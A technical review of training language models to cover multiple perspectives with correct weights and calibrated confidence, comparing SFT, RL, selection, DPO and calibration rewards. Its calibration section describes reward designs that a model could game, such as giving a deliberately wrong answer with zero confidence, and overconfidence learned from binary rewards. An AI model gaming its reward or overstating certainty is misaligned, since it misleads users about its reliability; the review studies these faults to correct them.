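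The neutrality scores partly measure whether a model gives both sides when asked for one, rather than how well it answers open questions. Six of the ten templates take a side or ask the model to take one. One reads: "I endorse [topic]. Can you give me some pro arguments on the subject?" When the topic was factory farming, the untrained model listed four arguments in favour, as the user had asked. Both trained models also gave arguments against. The test counts the one-sided list as a failure, so some of the 52 points came from teaching the model to override such requests. A developer who also wants steerable pluralism would need demonstrations that show when to give one side and when to give all of them.

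RL also had more data than SFT. The reward model learned from 168 scored answers that SFT never used, 128 of which were not neutral. The study shows the combined benefit of adding rewards and the extra ratings, which is the practical choice a developer faces, but it can't show how much of that benefit came from the method and how much from the data. A stricter comparison would have given SFT more good answers, as many as the writers could have produced in the time they spent on the answers SFT didn't use. That might not have been many, since biased answers were quick to write.

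The automatic judge is another weak point. It disagreed with the human label on 5 percent of the 300 written answers, an error rate larger than the 1.8-point gain from RL. It may do worse on the trained models' answers, because many of the written answers were easy cases. Nearly 30 percent of them scored 1 or less, a range for answers that covered only one perspective or used insulting language. The only evidence for the two quality measures is that the judges' labels followed the annotators' scores.

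None of the three measures tests whether the details are true. In one printed example, the model trained with SFT and RL wrote that the US tax authority classified cryptocurrency as property in 2022, but it did so in 2014. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their models' answers contain invented facts and doubt that so little training could prevent this. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers that look detailed, RL can make false details more common along with true ones. The rise in supporting detail from 51 to 69 percent is an improvement only to the extent that the new details are correct.

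The age of the model matters most for the neutrality result. PaLM 2 gave neutral answers 40 percent of the time by default and 81 percent when told what neutrality meant. Current models follow instructions much better, so demonstrations would probably do less to improve their coverage of both sides. The gains in quality may be more likely to carry over to current models, because the demonstrations would still include plain answers that a reward could score below fuller ones, but an experiment on one old model can't show whether they would.

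The study also doesn't account for how much support each view has. The drinking-age answer that scored 4 didn't indicate how many people hold each view, and the researchers deliberately let peer-reviewed studies and widespread moral positions appear on equal terms, although Wikipedia's policy also asks for due weight. On compulsory voting, an answer that divides support equally among three views could probably score as well as one with the correct 60/30/10 split. The results are good evidence about teaching a model to cover the sides informatively, but almost no evidence about teaching it how much support each side has.

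### Could selection replace reinforcement learning?

Best-of-10 selection does not change the answering model, but with the added instruction it reduced oversimplification more than SFT did, and its answers included supporting detail more often than those of the LoRA version. It also beat RL without SFT on five of the six measures in the table. Selection and RL used the same reward model, so RL had not trained the answering model to produce everything that the reward model could detect.

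A short calculation shows what selection does. Rank all the answers that a model might give to a question by reward, and let u be the share that score below a given answer. Ignoring ties, choosing the best of n samples multiplies that answer's probability by

n · uⁿ⁻¹

With n = 10, an answer at the very top becomes ten times as likely, one at the 90th percentile about four times as likely, and a median one only 0.02 times as likely. RL with a KL penalty has a similar effect. Its objective is highest when

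p(y) = p₀(y) · exp( R(y) / β ) / Z

where p₀ is again the starting model, β the price of the KL penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Both methods multiply the starting probabilities by a factor that rises with the reward, so selection, like RL, can't produce an answer that the starting model never gives.

That limit probably explains best-of-10's low neutrality score. If each of the untrained model's answers had an independent 40 percent chance of being neutral, ten samples would include a neutral one more than 99 percent of the time, but best-of-10 selected one only 54 percent of the time. Either the reward model often scored neutral answers below others, or the untrained model almost never wrote a neutral answer to some questions. The second explanation is likely because the templates are one-sided, and it would also explain why RL without SFT did poorly.

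Generating ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, but a developer can do it once, during training, and then use the selected answers as demonstrations. By the derivation for SFT, the model that best imitates those answers gives them with the same raised probabilities and needs only one sample per question. In principle, ordinary SFT can therefore teach much of what RL would. Hoffmann and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't report best-of-10 selection from a model that had already had SFT, which would have shown whether RL was necessary once the model could write neutral answers.

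An older experiment at DeepMind comes close to that missing test. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups of people in the UK for their opinions on questions such as whether to tax unhealthy food. A 70-billion-parameter model read the opinions and wrote statements that the group might agree on. They trained the model with SFT on statements that earlier participants had rated at least 6 out of 7 for quality. A reward model then used each member's opinion to predict how much that member would agree with each of 16 candidate statements, and the system chose the one with the highest average predicted agreement.

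Participants significantly preferred the system's choices to statements from a similar fine-tuned model without the ranking step. So selection added something that SFT on highly rated answers had not. But Bakker and colleagues had filtered the SFT examples by quality, not agreement, to keep a variety of views among the candidates. SFT on the statements with the most agreement might have done better.

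Seeking agreement is also a different aim from presenting multiple perspectives. In one example, two of three participants thought speed limits were mostly fine and the third wanted them lowered. The system's statement called current limits appropriate and suggested educating drivers about pollution. It included some of the third participant's reasons but left out the view that limits should be lowered.

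### Learning from pairs of answers

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on pairs of answers in which one is better, and needs neither a separate reward model nor RL. It starts from the formula above for the model that RL aims at. Solving it for the reward gives

R(y) = β · log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) + β · log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when two answers are compared. The model's own probabilities therefore imply how much better one answer is than the other. DPO puts this implied difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and makes the better answer more likely to win:

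DPO loss = − log σ( β · log( p(good) / p₀(good) ) − β · log( p(bad) / p₀(bad) ) )

where σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Suppose a model gives the correct weighted answer on compulsory voting a probability of 0.2 and a one-sided answer 0.4. Before training, the loss on that pair is 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities and β is 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41. Unlike SFT, DPO has a term for the answer to avoid, so it could use the biased answers in the Google dataset. The four answers on the drinking age, with scores of 0, 2, 4 and 4.33, would make six pairs if they all replied to the same question.

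Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, compared DPO with selecting the best of several summaries. They gave Llama 3.1 8B articles from the left and the right on a political topic and asked it to summarise one side's position. For selection, the model wrote nine summaries and a larger model chose the best, scoring each on how many of that side's main points it included and whether it added anything the articles didn't support. For DPO, they used the same scores to pair the model's better summaries with its worse ones, trained it on the pairs and repeated the process.

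Human annotators then listed the key points in the articles and checked them against the summaries:

| Method | Key points included | Key points missed | Unsupported points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain prompt | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| best of nine | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| DPO | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

DPO did best on all three measures, though the differences are small compared with the variation between summaries. After training, it also needs to generate only one summary per request. More elaborate prompting, such as having several copies of the model debate or asking one to revise its own draft, helped much less than selection. Selection and DPO both did worse when the scorer only counted overlapping words.

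These results suggest that preference training can improve the coverage of a political view without a conventional RL stage and without increasing unsupported claims. The finding on unsupported claims is valuable because Hoffmann and colleagues never measured them. But Ri and colleagues still needed a model to score the summaries, and they didn't run SFT on the best of the nine, so we don't know how much the rejected summaries added. Their task was also easier in one respect, because the summariser was given the articles. A model answering a question about compulsory voting from memory must already have learned the arguments, and better training on pairs can't supply the ones it hasn't learned.

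## Whether each position gets the right weight

Whatever the training method, a model learns how much weight to give each position from its demonstrations, scorer or teacher. Somebody therefore has to decide the right weights before training starts. Most tests of multi-perspective answers check only whether each position appears, so they can't show whether that person chose well.

### What the weights should match

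An answer could weight each position by the share of experts who hold it, the share of the public who hold it, or the strength of the evidence for it, or it could give every position equal space. These targets can differ sharply. Suppose the scholars still split 60/30/10 on compulsory voting, but a poll finds the public split 35/55/10, with a majority for fines. Then "most people favour fines" and "most scholars would keep voting voluntary" are both true, so an answer has to specify which group it describes.

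The best-known rule on this is Wikipedia's policy of due weight. Articles should represent the significant viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, not in opinion polls or among editors. A view that only a tiny minority holds gets little or no space outside articles about that view, so the article on the Earth doesn't weigh the case for a flat Earth. Under the policy, weight also depends on the length of a passage and its place in the article, among other things. An answer on voting could state the 60/30/10 split correctly and still give payments too much weight by spending most of its length on them.

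The rule exists to prevent false balance, which is easy to build into a dataset by accident. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected debatable questions for *DebateQA* and had GPT-4 extract points of view on each from web pages. In their illustration, the points of view on how crop circles form include natural phenomena and signs left by extraterrestrial beings. A model that learned to give each entry equal space would present the extraterrestrial explanation as a leading hypothesis.

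Equal space also depends on how the positions are counted. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence without any change in human opinion. If a list of three positions splits "fine non-voters" into small fines and large fines, the share for fines rises from a third to a half. This happens in one DebateQA entry on whether birth order affects personality, where two of the three points of view are much the same, namely that birth order has little or no effect on the main personality traits. Expert shares are more robust, because splitting the 30 percent of experts who favour fines into 20 and 10 still leaves fines with 30 percent in total.

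Strength of evidence is the most attractive target for factual questions. If a large new trial contradicts what most of a profession believes, a reader would want to know about it. But a developer can't look up strength of evidence as a number and has to ask someone, usually an expert, to judge it. This target also gives no guidance on the parts of a question that depend on values.

### The case for and against counting experts

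Counting experts makes the most sense for the factual parts of a question. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer, and each of 101 experts independently has a 60 percent chance of finding it, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. Most readers can't assess the evidence themselves, so the split among people who can is very useful to them, and surveys can measure it.

Experts' errors are rarely independent, though, because scholars in one field read the same papers and train in the same departments. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.2, averaging a hundred estimates reduces the error only about as much as averaging five independent ones. The split among experts would still describe the field correctly, but it would be much weaker evidence about who is right than if their errors were independent.

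It can also be unclear who the experts are. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) surveyed philosophers and computer scientists on several definitions of knowledge, which matter for whether language models know anything. Forty-nine percent of the philosophers disagreed with defining knowledge as true belief, while 52 percent of the computer scientists agreed with it. A model could truthfully report that experts lean either way, depending on which group it counted. Pooling the two groups would hide the division. Wu and Bodhwani give an extreme case in which two groups of equal size split 80/20 and 20/80. A model that swapped the two groups' splits would still match the combined split of 50/50.

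Experts can also misjudge what their own field believes. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. It focused on controversies where the field's picture of its own views might be inaccurate, for instance because a few dominant voices had shaped it. This is a problem for a model that infers expert opinion from text, and for Wikipedia's rule, because the amount written in favor of a position may not reflect how many people hold it.

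Even with a good survey, somebody must decide whether all experts count equally. The Kent Clark Center, which polls leading economists on policy, publishes both the plain votes and a version that weights each vote by the economist's stated confidence. If the 30% of scholars who favour fines had an average confidence of 8 out of 10 and the others averaged 5, weighting by confidence would turn 60/30/10 into about 51/41/8. Either version is acceptable, but an answer has to make clear which one it uses.

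The most serious objection concerns values. A scholar of elections knows more than most people about how fines affect turnout, but has no special knowledge of how much the freedom to abstain is worth. Philosophers do specialise in such judgments, but *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) cites research showing that they too have cognitive biases. There is also a good argument that, in a democracy, everyone's values should count equally in deciding what the law should be.

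A sensible compromise is to report the opinions of different groups on different parts of the question. An answer on compulsory voting could report how many scholars expect a fine to raise turnout, and how many citizens think people have a right to stay at home. This takes more words than reporting a single split of opinion, but each figure comes from people whose opinion is relevant to that part.

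### How the reward decides the weights

Once a developer has chosen a target, the reward has to favour answers that match it, and some natural choices don't. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the experts' shares, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ the shares that an answer states. One scorer that works draws an expert at random, gives that expert's position a value of 1 and the others 0, and adds up the squared gaps between these values and the answer's shares. If the expert holds position i, the penalty is

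(1 − sᵢ)² + (sum of sⱼ² over the other positions) = Σ sⱼ² − 2sᵢ + 1

Averaging over all the experts gives

Σ sⱼ² − 2 Σ pⱼsⱼ + 1 = Σ (sⱼ − pⱼ)² + 1 − Σ pⱼ²

This is the Brier score for more than two options. The answer affects only the first sum on the right, which is zero when the stated shares equal the true ones. The rest comes to 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 0.54, which is the lowest possible average. Here is how this penalty compares with two simpler scores:

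| Shares stated (voluntary / fines / payments) | Coverage (higher is better) | Share given to the majority view (higher is better) | Average quadratic penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| equal thirds | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

Scoring by coverage penalises the one-sided answer but doesn't distinguish between the other three. A reward for naming the majority view gives the one-sided answer the highest score. A fairer-looking variant draws an expert at random and rewards the share that the answer gives to that expert's position. The one-sided answer still scores best, averaging 0.60, compared with 0.46 for the honest answer and 0.33 for equal thirds. Moving one point of share from fines to voluntary voting raises the reward for 60 percent of the experts and lowers it for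 only 30 percent, so the best strategy is to move every point. Only the quadratic penalty ranks the honest answer first.

The choice of which group the scorer draws from matters as much as the scoring formula. When the scorer draws from the scholars, an answer that states the public's shares of 35/55/10 receives an average penalty of 0.665, almost exactly the penalty for equal thirds. Confusing the public with the scholars is therefore penalized about as heavily as false balance.

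Drawing one expert at a time makes this reward very noisy. An answer that states 70/20/10 has an average penalty of 0.56, slightly worse than the honest answer's 0.54, but it beats the honest answer the 60 percent of the time that the scorer draws someone who favours voluntary voting. The average difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 320 draws. A developer with the full survey can avoid this noise by computing the average directly, but the survey has its own sampling error. With 52 respondents, a share of 60 percent has a standard error of about seven points. Wu and Bodhwani recommend carrying this uncertainty into the evaluation, which here would mean not penalising an answer for being a few points off.

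The penalty is also too lenient towards some serious faults. Three quite different answers all average 0.56:

| Answer | Fault | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 20 / 10 | shares slightly wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70 / 30 / 0 | leaves out payments | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 50 / 30 / 10, and 10 for an invented position | adds a view nobody holds | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Leaving out a position that one expert in ten holds adds no more to the penalty than a small error in the figures does. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point about total variation distance, and recommend pairing any overall measure of error with a check for missing positions. They also insist on measuring validity alongside coverage. The two columns show that coverage detects the omitted position and validity detects the invented one. A developer could build a penalty for omissions into the formula by using the negative logarithm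 of the share given to the drawn expert's position. That score is also proper, but it becomes infinite if that position gets no share, so one very rare view could dominate the training.

### What existing tests of balance measure

OvertonBench, a benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, measures coverage by asking people who hold each view whether an answer represents it. Models averaged 0.35 to 0.41. A low average could mean that every model misses the same views or that each misses different ones. Pooling the best answers of all eight models raised coverage only to 0.69, leaving many views that no model represented. Satisfying only one group per question would have scored 0.17, which implies roughly six groups per question.

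When each group is weighted by its size, an answer that satisfied only the largest group would have scored 0.52, and seven of the eight models scored lower than that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view still disagree about whether an answer represents it, so a large group's average rating may not reach the threshold of 4 out of 5. The low scores therefore don't necessarily mean that models often fail to represent even the most common view.

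The same threshold could favour equal weights over accurate ones. Someone who favours paying voters might not feel "mostly represented" by an answer that gives the idea one sentence in ten, although that reflects its support among scholars. An answer that gives each of three positions equal space would then have higher coverage than the weighted one. The study didn't test this.

Later work made the score depend less on how prominent a position is in the answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had shown that a language model acting as a judge could predict people's ratings well enough to rank the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.88. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* changed the judge's instructions so that it checked only whether the answer contained at least one perspective that clearly matched a given user's view, rather than estimating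 whether the whole answer represented that user. This is fairer to answers that set out several positions, but a single clear sentence about fines can now count as much as a full page.

DebateQA uses written reference answers instead of ratings. For each of its 2,941 questions, Xu and colleagues retrieved three to five web pages from domains they considered trustworthy, such as .edu and .gov. GPT-4 extracted the points of view and expanded each into a short explanation, and annotators removed 767 inadequate ones. To score an answer, DebateQA gives it to a small language model with a request to restate it, then measures the probability the model assigns to every token of each reference explanation. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability, so it is 8 if every token has a probability of one in eight. An answer that covers a reference well makes that reference easier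 to predict, which lowers its perplexity. The score is the sum of the perplexities of all the references, and lower is better.

This measure correlated well with human rankings of answers (0.83). But it counts every reference once, so an explanation involving aliens gets as much weight as one involving the weather. The annotators checked that the pages supported each point of view and that it answered the question, but they didn't check whether a reasonable number of informed people held it.

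DebateQA separately scores whether an answer acknowledges that the question is disputed. The 12 models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generally did this well but varied considerably in how many perspectives they covered. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 disputed factual claims from the database Wikidata. None acknowledged the disputes reliably, and letting models reason before they answered hurt more often than it helped. Models may recognise a familiar controversy from its wording but miss a dispute over a fact that looks routine.

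The PluralEval framework, from *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, takes its references from what people write in natural discussions. It breaks their comments into separate claims, groups the ones that overlap, and checks which groups an answer covers. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief. This is a fault in weighting as well as coverage, because the share of scholars who favour fines doesn't depend on who is asking. A developer could test for it by asking the same question as a supporter and as an opponent of fines, and checking that both answers give the same shares. The references are also limited, because people who comment in online discussions are neither a representative sample of the public nor a panel of experts.

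*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) measures coverage and proportions separately, which is closer to what weighted answers require. It sorts the sentences of book reviews by subject, then groups reviews that combine subjects in similar ways. It reports how many of these groups the model's reviews reach. It also compares the model's distribution across groups with that of human reviews, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. In the voting example, the divergence from the experts' split is about 0.05 for equal thirds and zero for weights that match it, so this measure can distinguish two answers that coverage can't. But the paper applies it to many sampled reviews, so it shows whether a model's output varies as people's does, not whether a single answer tells a reader how opinion divides.

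Another standard is approval. Stray and colleagues define a politically neutral answer by how the two sides of an issue rate it. They first exclude any answer if another gets higher approval from one side and at least as much from the other. From the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Suppose three answers get approval scores from the two sides of 0.80 and 0.40, 0.65 and 0.63, and 0.50 and 0.50. The third has no gap, but it is excluded because both sides prefer the second. The second is then chosen because its gap is 0.02, compared with 0.40 for the first.

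The researchers tested this with 200 prompts adapted from Reddit posts, which ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Answers to partisan prompts earned significantly less approval. The balanced answers, with a paragraph for each side, were most often the neutral choice. But the researchers chose issues on which American opinion is most divided, where equal space and due weight are nearly the same. Their results therefore can't show how readers would respond to equal space on a lopsided question.

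Stray and colleagues mention that some people may prefer approval in proportion to the size of each side. Taken literally, this would be a bad target when opinion splits 90/10, because it would favour an answer that most of the small group disliked. A weighted answer is meant to describe both groups accurately, and both could approve of it. Approval also doesn't separate accuracy from other qualities. Participants rated the answers for bias, fairness, inclusion and how well they summarised the issue, and the ratings all correlated strongly. The researchers take this as a sign that they measured one stable attitude. That is useful for studying trust, but it means that a reader's approval can't be used to check whether "six in ten" was correct.

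### How models compare with surveys of experts

Several studies have compared models directly with experts, usually by asking a model to answer a survey as an expert would. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) gave 15 models 885 propositions from the Kent Clark Center's panels, to which economists had given 45,983 responses. Each model answered each proposition once, on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, chose the economists' most common answer 65 percent of the time, and the worst, Grok 4.1, did so 45 percent of the time.

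Agreement was lowest on the questions where the economists disagreed most, and these are the questions where weights matter. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because when votes are spread over several labels, the most common one may lead by only a vote or two. With one answer per question, the study can't show whether a model could accurately report how the economists split.

The totals over all the questions give only a rough indication, because a model's totals could match the economists' exactly even if it were wrong about every proposition. The economists' figures in the paper include abstentions, which models couldn't choose. Without abstentions, 56.5 percent of the economists' answers agreed with the proposition to some degree, 25.6 percent were uncertain and 17.9 percent disagreed. The models' figures were 60.0, 12.5 and 27.5 percent, so models were about half as likely to be uncertain.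 They also almost never chose "strongly agree", which made up 16 percent of the economists' answers.

Gürdal and Torul also found that 13 of the 15 models sided more readily with market-oriented economists than with interventionist ones, and that 13 agreed slightly more with Nobel laureates than with other panel members. The second result is consistent with the concern about inferring expert opinion from text, since laureates' views appear in print more often than their numbers justify.

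Philosophers are a harder test because they disagree about so much. Shi and Haupt gave models the profiles of 277 professional philosophers, including their specialisms and where they got their doctorates, and asked each model to answer 100 survey questions as each philosopher would. The philosophers' own answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models'. The models also exaggerated the links between positions on different questions, and gave specialists in the same field answers that were too similar.

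Part of that gap comes from the study's design. Shi and Haupt set the models to always give their most probable answer. Suppose a profile reveals nothing about a scholar's view on compulsory voting, and the model assigns the three answers probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, matching the true split among scholars. It would answer "voluntary" for every scholar and show no variation, even though its probabilities were correct. The two sets of answers also cover different mixes of people and questions. The philosophers answered only 19 percent of the questions, mostly in areas they knew, whereas the models answered between 36 and 70 percent.

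Other simulations also produced too little disagreement, or the wrong kind. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) simulated a panel of chief financial officers who rate their optimism from 0 to 100, and the simulated answers were about 25 percent less spread out than the real ones. The spread depended heavily on how much past data the model had. It was 26 percent of the real spread for people answering for the first time, but 90 percent for a group with much more history. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models playing security experts agreed only weakly with the real experts and with one another, and weren't very consistent when asked the same thing twice, which looks more like noise than false consensus.

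*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) reports the opposite result. It simulated physicists and philosophers of science, and the distribution of simulated answers closely resembled that of each human group. For the physicists, the model received little more than a discipline and a career stage. So a model can sometimes reproduce how experts divide on a question without detailed profiles, but the studies differ too much in their questions and methods to show when.

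All of these studies asked models to vote as experts, but a weighted answer requires a different skill, which is reporting how experts vote. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Meister and colleagues that models are generally more accurate when they state a population's distribution of opinion than when they reproduce it through sampled answers. If this also holds for expert opinion, the simulations make models look worse at weighting than they are. One could test this by asking a model what share of philosophers accept each position and comparing its figures with the survey.

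No published study seems to have trained a model on the share of experts who hold each position and then checked the shares the model states in its answers. Shi and Haupt came closest. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on 3,434 answers from 226 philosophers, pairing each philosopher's real stance with its opposite. After training, the average variance of the model's answers to a question fell from 0.042 to 0.028, even further below the philosophers' 0.062.

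They preferred DPO to SFT because SFT would treat each philosopher's position as the truth. For learning shares, that reasoning is backwards. Suppose 60 percent of the pairs favour one stance, 40 percent favour its opposite, and the model starts with even odds. The DPO loss is lowest when

p(majority stance) / p(minority stance) = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, the value Shi and Haupt used, this ratio is about 58, so the model would give the majority stance 98 percent of the time. With β at 1, it would keep the 60/40 split. SFT on the same answers aims for 60/40 without needing a β, and Suh and colleagues' experiments on public surveys suggest it can get close. This calculation may not explain the drop in variance, because Shi and Haupt's short training run may have stopped well before DPO's optimum and their test recorded only the most probable answers. But it does show that DPO on individual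 opinions is a risky way to teach a model how opinion divides.

The data for a better experiment exist. The PhilPapers survey records the positions of 1,785 philosophers on 100 questions, and the economists' panels cover hundreds more. A developer could train a model on some of these questions to state the share of experts who hold each position, then test it on the rest. The training would use the quadratic penalty with checks on coverage and validity. The test questions would have to be recent, because a model may remember published results. In Gürdal and Torul's study, Gemini 1.5 Pro made significantly larger errors on propositions from just after its training data ended, although Claude 3 Haiku did not.

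## Whether stated confidence stays calibrated

An answer on compulsory voting might give all three positions their correct shares and still mislead readers if the model states a figure it is unsure of as firmly as a well-known fact. Most readers can't check the claims, so they depend on the model's stated confidence matching how often it is right. Both the rewards and the teachers used in training can weaken that match.

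### Why a right-or-wrong reward gives no reason to admit doubt

RL on questions with known answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose someone asks whether a $20 fine would raise turnout by at least five points, and "yes" has a 70 percent chance of being right. Answering "yes" gets an average reward of 0.7, whether the model adds "certainly" or "probably". Admitting ignorance gets 0, so the model never does worse by guessing.

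Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that stated confidence counts. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

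p − [ p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² ] = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, this is highest when q = p. The reward is then p², so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. In the example about fines, the average rewards are:

| Answer and stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | Squared penalty alone | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes", 100% | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| "yes", 70% | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 |
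| "no", 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| an answer certain to be wrong, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the squared penalty alone, a model does best by giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues criticize earlier methods that rewarded only calibration for this problem. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, the problem returns even when the model is also rewarded for correctness. If its best answer had less than about a 65 percent chance of being right, the model would get a higher expected reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

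### What RLCR achieved

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them, and compute

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90 percent confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60 percent, of which 24 are right. The first bin is off by 0.15 and the second has no error. The first bin holds 60 percent of the answers, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09. A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and always states 70 percent confidence has an ECE of zero, but readers can't use that confidence to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

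Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, from trivia to mathematics:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets |
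|---|---|---|---|---|
| before RL | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the expected calibration error (ECE) was almost exactly one minus the accuracy on both kinds of test, as it would be for a model that always claims to be certain. The ECE fell on HotpotQA because the model got more answers right, and rose only on the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed. The HotpotQA result therefore doesn't fit Damani and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary RL hurts calibration.

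RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets it halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. When the researchers asked the same unfamiliar question several times, the model sometimes gave contradictory answers with confidences that added up to more than 100 percent.

The reward improved calibration more than the prompt did. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without such an analysis. In a separate experiment on mathematics, training on 500 demonstrations of how to analyse uncertainty, followed by RLCR, gave the best calibration. But accuracy on other subjects was 44 percent, compared with 51 percent for RLCR without the demonstrations.

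### A teacher that has seen the solution

Distillation can produce overconfidence in a different way. In self-distillation, a kind of on-policy distillation, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees a correct solution or a demonstration.

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce argue that the student also learns unjustified certainty. They asked models to end each answer with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85". The teacher sees the solution, so it rightly gives most of its probability to values near 1.0. Training pushes the student towards the same values, but a student that could solve the problem in only three of eight attempts should state a confidence of about 0.375.

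The student cannot learn to reproduce the teacher's confidence from the question alone, because that confidence depends on a solution the student will never see. Developers also choose solutions that help, so the teacher succeeds more often than the student would, and the confidence the student is trained to match is too high on average.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation), changes only the confidence value used in training. The student attempts each question eight times without seeing the solution, and a program checks the attempts and computes the success rate. If three attempts succeed, the researchers replace the stated confidence with 0.375 in both the student's answer and the teacher's prompt, then distil as before. Because the confidence line comes last, the change has almost no effect on how the student learns to reason. The researchers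 recompute the success rate during training, so the target rises as the student improves.

Eight attempts worked much better than a few. With one attempt, the target is always 0 or 1, so the most common target for a student that succeeds 70 percent of the time is 1.0. The model trained this way stayed overconfident. The reverse divergence may explain part of this overconfidence, since it favours committing to one option.

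For Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice chemistry questions, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.8% | 0.143 |
| plain RL (GRPO) | 74.5% | 0.169 |
| self-distillation (SDPO) | 80.6% | 0.157 |
| self-distillation with the remedy | 80.3% | 0.141 |

The remedy matched RLCR's calibration with far higher accuracy, but most of that accuracy came from self-distillation, and the remedy itself lowered the ECE by only 0.016. It helped more on a second task, choosing and calling software tools, where it cut the ECE from 0.298 to 0.133. With Olmo-3-7B on the chemistry questions, RLCR was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.229 compared with 0.241 for the remedy.

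Zhang and colleagues attribute RLCR's low accuracy to a trade-off between calibration and capability. RLCR scored almost 9 points below plain RL in their chemistry test, but less than 1 point below it in the HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues. The expected reward contains no such trade-off, since giving the most likely answer is still the best strategy. The lower accuracy could come from the difficulty of optimising two goals at once, or from how Zhang's team at Salesforce set up RLCR, a rival's method, on its own tasks.

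### Does distillation widen the gap?

Zhang and colleagues also claim that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse than it was before training, but their own figures show the reverse. They measure overconfidence as average stated confidence minus accuracy, given here in percentage points. SDFT, a version of self-distillation, gives the teacher a written demonstration, while SDPO gives it one of the student's successful attempts.

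| Model and task | Before training | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 58.7 | 48.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 32.4 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 49.3 | 43.0 | 31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.5 |

The gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank in all eight comparisons. Average confidence rose every time, as the argument predicts, but accuracy rose more. The results support the claim better when models are tested on a task they weren't trained on. After SDFT training on one task, the gap on the other was wider than before in all four cases, though by less than a point in three of them.

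Confidence may also have become less informative. On tool use, SDFT raised Qwen's average confidence to nearly 100 percent, and the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40 to 9 percent. That chance rose in two of the other three settings and fell in the third.

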